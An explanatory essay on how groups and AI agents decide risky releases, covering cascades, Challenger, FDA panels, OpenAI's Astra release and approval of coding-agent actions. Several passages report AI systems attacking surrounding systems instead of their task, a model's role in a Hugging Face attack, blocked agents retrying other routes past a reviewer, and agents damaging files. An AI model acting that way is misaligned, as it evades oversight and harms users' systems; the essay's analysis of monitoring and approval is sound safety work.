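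A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), found no improvement in decisions from an AI facilitator. In it, 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without one. However, 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of groups with a human one, differences that could easily be due to chance.

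If the groups with the AI facilitator had chosen by counting the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. The groups' choices depended more on what they heard about the city they had all been led to favour than on what they heard about the best one. So people also seem to give decisive facts too little weight after hearing them, a problem the AI groups mostly did not have.

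Members' starting opinions may explain why one experiment found a benefit and the other did not. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three began by favoring the right one. In the city task, all five members' facts pointed to the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model that argued against hasty agreement. A release committee whose members all want to launch looks more like the city groups.

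In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real money among charities, a decision with no right answer. The paper reports two studies with a total of 879 people. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because groups already agreed so much that there was little room to improve. People still preferred to have a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but it did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal.

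The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups with one particular facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller than groups without a facilitator did. The chat records suggest that facilitators gave members' proposals, including unusual ones, extra weight by repeating them. An AI summarising a safety meeting might likewise give extra weight to one member's guess about the chance of harm. These experiments found effects on accuracy, satisfaction and the division of money, but none measured willingness to take risks.

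### Voting before talking

Members who vote aloud in turn can lose most of the benefit of deciding as a group. Suppose nine people judge whether a release is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and safe and unsafe releases are equally common. If they vote by secret ballot, the majority is wrong 9.9% of the time.

Now suppose that they vote in turn, that each gives an earlier member's opinion as much weight as their own, and that they follow their own opinion if the count is even. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if she privately disagrees, because her opinion is outnumbered two to one. Her vote then tells the fourth member nothing new, so he should join them too. The first two agree with probability

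0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

and whenever they do, all nine votes are the same. The majority is now wrong 16% of the time. Economists call this an *information cascade*. A nine-to-nothing vote looks like overwhelming evidence, but it may contain only two people's opinions.

Real people don't follow this logic exactly, but earlier votes do influence them. In experiments that James Davis and colleagues published in 1988, mock juries took public straw polls, and the order of voting swayed the members who voted later. Announcing opinions before any vote can also do harm. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), found that people who learned what the others preferred paid less attention to later facts and were worse at solving hidden profiles.

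AI reviewers can also defer to other members' verdicts, as they did in Hu and Qu's safety panels. A secret first vote would have preserved their original judgements. But those reviewers saw all six peers' verdicts at once, so the experiment does not show whether speaking order matters.

A private first vote is not enough by itself. Everyone in the hiring experiment recorded a choice before the chat began, and two-thirds of the groups without a facilitator still failed. The vote keeps opinions independent, but it does not bring out the facts behind them. It seems sensible for members to write down their votes, discuss facts before preferences, and then vote again without seeing one another's answers. (The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory panels now vote at the same time rather than in turn.)

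All this concerns accuracy. If all nine members are too willing to take risks, a secret ballot won't correct that. Secrecy might still reduce a risky shift caused by social comparison, but not one caused by one-sided arguments.

### Dissent on request

Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, who can disagree without being blamed because disagreeing is their assigned role. But the others can dismiss the objections for the same reason.

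In work published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. A devil's advocate could make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. A committee that wants the benefits of dissent should therefore look for a member with real doubts and protect that person, rather than assign someone the role. This evidence is about the quality of people's thinking, not how much risk they accept.

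An AI has no career to lose by dissenting, so it might seem well suited to the role of devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM devil's advocate to groups that were also receiving an AI's recommendation. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the advocate argued against it. That would help groups like those that followed the COMPAS program too readily.

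Other experiments mostly show that people like having the AI in the group. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, assigned three "seniors" and one "junior" to each of 12 groups and told them that the seniors could award the junior a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. When an AI raised a counterargument about every eight messages, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. Members did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. The tasks had no right answer, so the higher satisfaction does not mean that the groups chose better.

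*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, tested a way to help the junior directly. Some juniors in its 24 groups could send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion without the seniors knowing. Juniors took a larger part in the discussion, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

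Protecting dissenters can make a group bolder or more careful, depending on which option the dissenters favour. The instructions in this set-up steered the seniors toward a safe, proven option and the junior toward a riskier one with more potential. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so the pressure in these groups was on the member who favoured more risk. In a company where the senior people want to launch, the same pressure would silence those urging caution.

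Telling an agent to disagree can help or harm an AI group. Li and colleagues told some members of four-agent groups to oppose the others on hidden profile tasks. One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. These figures come from only three tasks. On a wider set of 18 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 17.3% of the time without dissenters, so its high accuracy and the harm from dissent may both depend on those three tasks. Operators would have to test an assigned dissenter on their own model and cases before trusting it.

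### The chair's instructions

Many systems let one agent make the final decision. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how much that agent's instructions matter by simulating a hospital department of seven agents and giving it 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The opening reports on each case were identical in every run. Only the instructions to the chair, who made the decision, and to the chair's deputy changed.

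A chair given no particular style decided to operate at once in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93%, a consultative chair in 52%, and an avoidant chair, instructed to dwell on risks, in 2%. The effects were similar with a second model and with reworded instructions.

This is a large change in how readily a group goes ahead, but it isn't purely a change in appetite for risk. Nearly all the chairs still planned surgery, and they differed mainly on whether to do more tests first. The autocratic chair ordered an average of 0.7 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the neutral chair and 5.1 for the avoidant one, so its decisions also left more unchecked. We can't say which chair was right, because waiting has dangers too, and Bai and colleagues did not count the treatment the real patients received as the correct answer.

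A strong-willed chair can also make a group look more reliable than it is. Three runs of the same case all gave the same decision in 50% of cases with the neutral chair, 85% with the autocratic one and 90% with the avoidant one. But a chair that nearly always gives the same answer will agree with itself whatever the case. If each run chose to operate at random with probability 0.933, three runs would agree with probability

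0.933³ + 0.067³ ≈ 0.81,

which is almost the 85% that the autocratic chair achieved. By a measure that corrects for this, neither persona made the department more consistent. They replaced random variation, or *noise*, with *bias*, a steady push in one direction.

One patient had both pressure on the spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs, which was at least a sign that the case was difficult. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, the patient's walking continued to get worse after that operation, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

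The chair's personality alone produced much of the effect. When the instructions described only the chair's character, not how it should act, the autocratic chair still operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%. A company that describes its chairing agent as "decisive" might be changing how readily the group acts without realising it. It can check by running the same cases with several descriptions and comparing how often the agent approves, as well as how consistent its decisions are.

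### Who may overrule whom

A reviewer who can overrule decisions can correct wrong ones but can also overturn right ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) separated the reviewer's skill from the reviewer's power.

In one of Ali's two tasks, an agent proposes a package of public projects that should stay within a budget, reach enough people in a protected group and have the greatest total benefit of any package that meets those two conditions. A proposal can therefore be correct, break a rule, or be allowed but not the best. A second agent reviews the proposal, recommends a package and records the figures behind its judgement.

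Ali then applied two override rules to the same review. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation always takes effect. Under an *evidence gate*, the original proposal stands unless a program can confirm from the record that it broke a rule and that the reviewer's replacement does not.

By design, the gate can never spoil a correct proposal or improve one that is allowed but not the best. How much this matters depends on what reviewers do, so Ali tested two small open models on 96 cases of each kind. The other task was choosing a policy that affects several parties, one of them protected. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the gate led to the best option than broad override did.

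| Task | Reviewer | Correct proposal | Proposal breaks a rule | Allowed but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy task, reviewers with broad power replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. On the project task, they still made many proposals worse, but they were also good at improving those that were allowed but not the best.

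The better rule therefore depends on how good the proposals are to begin with. Suppose that no project proposal breaks a rule and that a share *c* of them is correct. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate does better if

59.4*c* > 51.0(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* must be above 46%. With Mistral, it must be above 68%. On the policy task, a share of 7% is enough with either model. An unrestricted reviewer is thus most useful when the first agent is usually wrong and the reviewer is good at finding something better.

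The case for the gate is stronger when harm comes from breaking a rule. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gate made the final choice more likely to comply with the rules in all four combinations of model and task, by 1 to 28.5 points.

Ali also gave reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or pass it to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke a rule. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one. Neither model passed any case on, even though that option exists for cases a reviewer can't settle. Wording the choice more carefully is therefore not a dependable substitute for limiting the reviewer's power.

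These results are about accuracy and obeying rules, and they apply only where a program can check the evidence. In a release decision, it also matters what happens when the evidence falls short. If the release goes ahead unless an objector proves it unsafe, the gate will reduce false rejections but let through every danger that somebody suspects and cannot yet prove. If it goes ahead only when someone proves it safe, the same standard of evidence will hold back those dangers but reject more safe releases. Broad power to overrule can also work well, as it did for the safety lead in most of Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis teams, perhaps because the lead could test the program instead of just giving a second opinion.

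Authority can also belong to a position in a hierarchy rather than to a reviewer. Bai and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams of agents without a hierarchy wrote better reports than teams with one. This is weak evidence about risk, because writing a good report is quite different from refusing a dangerous release. Bai and colleagues also cite research in which leadership styles affected whether teams kept or corrected a wrong initial majority view, but made little difference to overall accuracy.

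### Stuck with an earlier decision

A committee may have to decide whether to continue a course of action that it has already approved but that is going badly. In *Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision Making* (1993), Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori assigned voting rules to groups facing this choice. Groups that had to be unanimous were more likely to continue than groups that could decide by majority.

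Part of the reason may be that members who have argued and made concessions to reach a decision everyone can accept don't want to reopen it. The paper's title links this to groupthink, but the rule itself creates the pressure to agree, even without a domineering leader or a close-knit group.

Requiring a unanimous vote to stop a failing project can also keep it going even without psychological biases, because one member who wants to continue can block the decision. Suppose that five members review the project and each independently wants to stop it with probability 0.7. A majority will vote to stop 83.7% of the time, but all five will agree to stop only 16.8% of the time.

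The opposite default, under which the project needs fresh unanimous approval to continue, avoids this problem because one doubtful member can end the project. In this example it would survive only 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400 reviews. Requiring unanimity therefore reduces risk when the vote is on whether to start something dangerous, but increases it when the vote is on whether to stop.

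## How have launch and release boards decided in practice?

There is less evidence about real boards than about laboratory groups, but it suggests that procedure can matter as much as members' opinions. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers who opposed launching found they had to prove it was dangerous. US drug panels had fewer unanimous votes after members stopped voting one at a time. An internal group at the AI developer OpenAI advises on whether a model is safe to release, but the company's leaders decide.

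### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets that a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. The presidential commission on the accident, often called the Rogers Commission, questioned the people who had argued about those seals the night before the launch.

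NASA approved launches through a chain of reviews. Contractors certified their own parts, managers at NASA's centres reviewed them, and then the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, approved the launch, followed by the head of space flight, Jesse Moore. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw them. A chain like this should reject many launches, because every level can stop one.

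The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past some of the primary ones and left jet-black soot. In a conference call that evening, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. When NASA officials asked him to quantify the danger, he said he didn't have the data. Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F (24°C) had also left soot.

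Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, backed him. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed their reading of the data. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, saying it might ground the shuttle until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto.

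Thiokol gave up that veto within about half an hour. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Thiokol staff went off the line. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason, Lund and Kilminster, decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. They had some evidence for their decision. In tests, O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them, and the managers expected the second ring to hold if the first failed.

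When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The disagreement never reached the top of the chain. Mulloy talked to Aldrich later that night about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings because he thought managers at his own level had settled the matter. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. In the morning, an ice crew measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster. The crew did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

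Group polarization does not explain this reversal. No engineer spoke in favour of launching, and Lund and Kilminster had both just advised against it, so polarization should have made the group more opposed. The reversal came after an important customer objected and a smaller group then made the decision.

The causes of the decision are hard to separate. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate NASA, which suggests that an incentive led them to accept more risk. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. If so, he may simply have misjudged the seals. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. Aldrich and Moore never had the chance to weigh the engineers' warning, so in their case the problem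 was a missing check.

### Proof of safety or proof of danger

Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. He had been looking for proof that the motor would fail, and agreed to the launch when he couldn't find any.

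A board with plenty of good evidence reaches the same answer whether it demands proof of safety or proof of danger. When there is too little evidence to prove either, the outcome depends on which one the board demands.

The shuttle's record shows how large that gap can be. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster on each flight is *p*, the chance of 24 successes in a row is

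(1 − *p*)²⁴.

If each flight has probability *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 11.7%. By the usual statistical standard, 24 successes therefore could not rule out a disaster on one flight in nine. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take 299 successes in a row. But the 24 successes could not show that the risk was high either, so a rule requiring proof of danger before stopping the launch would have allowed it, while a rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped it. The calculation also overstates the evidence for safety, because it treats the planned launch like the earlier flights, none of which had been nearly as cold.

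Which side should have to prove its case depends on how much harm each error would do. A failed launch can kill the crew, while a delay wastes time and money, so a board should usually refuse to launch when the evidence is this thin. Mulloy was right that a fixed limit of 53°F could delay launches by far more than one day, but that was a reason to test the seals in the cold before setting a permanent limit, not to fly the next morning. A board also can't demand complete proof of safety, since nobody could collect 299 successful flights without flying. It can decide beforehand what evidence is enough and who must supply it. Then, if somebody reverses the burden of proof halfway through a meeting, the others are more likely to notice.

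### Groupthink or a habit of exceptions?

The theory of groupthink fits only some details of the Challenger decision. Marshall's managers made their preference clear, and when nobody answered the final question, they took silence for agreement. In that theory, though, members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves. The participants here came from two organisations at three sites, and the engineers argued openly for much of the evening. They fell silent after their managers overruled them, which has more to do with rank than with a wish for harmony.

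The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to see damage to the seals as normal. Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, the damage seemed more acceptable, so people could follow the usual procedures and still approve a dangerous launch. She called this the *normalization of deviance*.

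The Commission found a similar pattern, in which NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In 1982, NASA had classed the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After serious erosion in 1985, it formally restricted launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row before Challenger. Aldrich and Moore knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the system that would have alerted Aldrich. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying in conditions that earlier flights had covered.

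Vaughan's account explains those years better than it explains the night before the launch. The engineers saw the cold as abnormal and objected because it was outside their experience. The reversed burden of proof and the pressure from NASA better explain why their managers overruled them. Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, blames the managers' private discussion. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, most discussion of the accident has followed the Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, of a hazard and failed to tell their superiors.

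These explanations call for different remedies. A devil's advocate would have added little to a meeting that already had two determined dissenters. Senior officials need to see every waiver and the reason for it, so that exceptions don't become a habit. Each approval could also carry a record of who opposed it and why, so that objections aren't lost on the way up. If Aldrich had received even one sentence about the engineers' warning, he could have asked to hear from them. After the accident, he and his colleagues said they would have stopped the launch, but they might still have gone ahead.

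### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a much larger record than a single disaster, which can't show how often a procedure fails. The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines and medical devices, and it asks panels of outside experts for advice on the most difficult applications. Until August 2007, panel members voted aloud in turn, explaining their votes as they went. The FDA then had them vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and give their reasons only after the count. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the new votes as still open rather than secret, but no longer oral.

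*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 1,091 votes from 563 meetings held before and after the change. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26%. After accounting for differences in the products, questions and panel members, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

One explanation is herding, in which members copy earlier votes and produce an information cascade. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, by Newham and Midjord, estimates that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but reports that only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herding. The second figure can be lower because a member who is willing to follow the others has no reason to do so when they agree with her or when their votes are divided.

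The other explanation is that people prepare differently when they can't wait to see how others vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* measures how broad each meeting's discussion was by mapping words so that those with similar meanings are close together, then calculating how widely the spoken words are spread. Discussions became broader after 2007, which statistically accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity. Members also divided the speaking time more equally, and the share of questions they addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants panel members to share facts that only they know, although a wider range of words doesn't necessarily mean more useful facts.

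*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a smaller study of one medical-device panel's votes from 1997 to 2005, found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. This doesn't fit the idea that later voters simply follow the others, but the study included only votes that were not unanimous, so it left out any meeting in which everyone had followed the first speakers. The pattern also appeared in meetings where members voted at the same time, which suggests that speaking order can matter even in a simultaneous vote.

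Fewer unanimous votes would not be an improvement if the panels' advice got worse. The table shows the share of new drugs the panels recommended and what later happened to the drugs the FDA approved.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that the panel recommended | 67.2% (78 of 116) | 72.1% (155 of 215) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
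| Drugs that gained a serious warning after approval | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |
| Drugs that already had a serious warning and got a stronger one | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |

The panels did not become significantly more or less willing to recommend a drug, so any improvement in their advice came from telling good drugs from bad ones more accurately rather than from greater caution.

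The evidence for that improvement is weaker than the percentages make it seem. There were only 11 withdrawals, six before the change and five after it. If the rate had stayed the same, there would have been about three or four before and seven or eight after. An analysis that accounted for how long each drug had been on sale found a significant fall only in new serious warnings. The record also can't show whether the panels rejected fewer good drugs, because there is no data on safety in use for a drug that never reaches patients.

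It is also unclear how much of the change the voting rule caused. Every panel switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time. The main results held in an analysis of only the three years on either side of the switch, and in comparisons of meetings with the same chair. These checks make a slow trend an unlikely explanation for the fall in unanimity, but they can't rule out the effect of another reform from the same period.

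The panels only advise the FDA, which can disagree. BioWorld reports that the agency followed the panel's recommendation in 78% of 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, and that it was more likely to do so when more of the members agreed. The new procedure made unanimity rarer, so it may have given the agency more room to use its own judgement. In a commentary quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Kanter writes that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". She adds that this need not be a problem if it reflects how much risk the public will accept for faster access to treatments. An independent vote can improve the advice an agency receives without changing how much risk the agency itself is willing to take.

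### Who decides at OpenAI

AI developers also have to decide whether a product is safe enough to release, but they don't publish transcripts as the FDA does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company examines what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

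The advisory group therefore has no veto. The board committee can delay a release, as Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* when OpenAI made the committee independent. But the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests. Moore was in a similar position at NASA. He could have stopped the launch, but the people who knew of the engineers' objections never told him.

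Under the framework, the advisory group looks for proof of safety. It recommends a release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Otherwise it can ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. As with the unilateralist's curse, one incautious company could lead others to take more risk. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since strict safeguards at one company achieve less when the same capability is available elsewhere. But a company under commercial pressure could also use it to justify relaxing its rules.

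### The release of Astra

OpenAI had to apply this policy to a much more dangerous model in August 2026. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

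On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

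OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classified the model as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

There was strong evidence that Astra could be dangerous. In tests, it found two unknown flaws while attacking widely used software and built a working attack on a well-protected browser. As evidence that the safeguards worked, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is reassuring, but how much so depends on the number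 of runs, as with the shuttle's 24 successes. Even 100 runs without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Others who defend computer systems were to get access later. For everyone else, monitoring software can interrupt the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A restricted release can keep much of the benefit and reduce the harm, though OpenAI expects the safeguards to block some legitimate work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took the more severe step of deactivating another model, which was unreleased and had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

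It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept to its 2025 policy. It paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Because this was not a complete halt, it was consistent with the policy only if OpenAI had already specified what a Critical model required. *Path to Astra* describes the dangers that the safeguards must cover and the model's test results, but gives no minimum score that Astra had to reach. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the decision was, or what result would have stopped the release.

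They also cannot tell whether there was a group shift without knowing what the advisers thought before they met. A company may hold back a model because of bad publicity or a recent security failure, so the delays don't prove that the procedure was good. If Astra never causes a disaster, that will be weak evidence that releasing it was right, since NASA had completed 24 safe shuttle flights under its procedure before the Challenger disaster.

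Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to judge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's hacking abilities before release. The framework provides for outside tests when they are "available and feasible" and lets the advisory group seek independent opinions on the evidence, but these outsiders have no vote.

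OpenAI also uses AI systems to monitor its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes programs that flag suspicious behaviour by a model and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. But *Path to Astra* mentions no AI that advised or voted on the release itself.

The Challenger disaster suggests that an outside evaluator's reporting line matters. An evaluator who reports only to the advisory group must rely on others to pass on a warning, as Thiokol's engineers had to. One who can also write directly to the board committee can reach people with the power to delay a release, even after the company's leaders consider the matter settled.

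## Can a stream of agent actions be approved one by one?

Approving an agent's actions one at a time is safe only if reviewers miss almost none of the harmful ones, because small risks add up over thousands of actions. In a large test, people clicking through prompts missed most dangerous commands. An AI reviewer missed far fewer, but still enough to matter over a long stretch of work. Operators therefore have to remove some of the risk before review by limiting what an agent can do, and save the strictest checks for irreversible actions.

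### How small risks add up

A release board may spend weeks on one decision, while someone reviewing a coding agent's commands may have thousands to approve and only seconds for each. A mistake about one command usually does less damage than a mistake about a release, but the reviewer has many more chances to make one.

Suppose 1 action in 200 is harmful and the reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones. The chance that a given action is both harmful and approved is 0.005 × 0.1, or 0.05%. Over *n* actions, the chance of at least one harmful approval is

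1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 2,000 actions. Halving the miss rate to 5% lowers this only to 39%. To bring it below 5%, the reviewer could miss no more than about one harmful action in 200.

Applying a stricter check only to irreversible actions does more good for the effort. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 actions are irreversible, and harmful ones are as common among them as elsewhere. The ordinary reviewer has a 9.5% chance of approving at least one harmful irreversible action. If a stricter check of those 200 misses only 1% of harmful actions, that chance falls to 1%. The chance of approving any harmful action falls only from 63% to 60%, but nearly all of the remaining risk is of repairable damage. This works only if the actions are sorted correctly, because an irreversible action labeled reversible never gets the stricter check.

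These figures also assume that the reviewer's misses are independent. If the reviewer instead approved all ten harmful actions in one project out of ten and none in the others, only 10% of projects would be harmed, though the average would still be one harmful approval per project.

### Who gives the approval

The simplest arrangement is to ask a person to approve every action, though fixed rules can reduce how often the person is asked. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides on the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

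An AI reviewer can approve actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review, since users can inspect and reverse those edits. A separate model reviews all riskier actions. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

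A blocked agent may try another route to the same result. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful attempt, an agent that makes three attempts has about a 27% chance of getting at least one approved.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that restricts which files and networks it can reach. When Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, a second agent can decide whether to approve the action in the user's place, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI's documentation advises adjusting the sandbox's limits with narrow permissions before teaching the reviewer to approve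 more. A broad permission, such as one to run any Python program, can remove those limits entirely.

### What people let through

Anthropic earlier reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions if only 1 in 200 were harmful.

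Planting dangerous actions gives a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though the people who got that far may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

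A person would also have added little as a second check. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making AI review the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Even with the AI reviewer, the 11% miss rate would give a 67% chance of at least one harmful approval in the 2,000-action example.

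Users who tire of prompts can also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not how it would affect the files, so the user had little basis for judging it.

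Field data suggest that people scrutinise agents' work less as they gain experience reviewing it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in people's earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, leaving reviewers less to criticise.

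Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents did not approve actions more carefully than other developers. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

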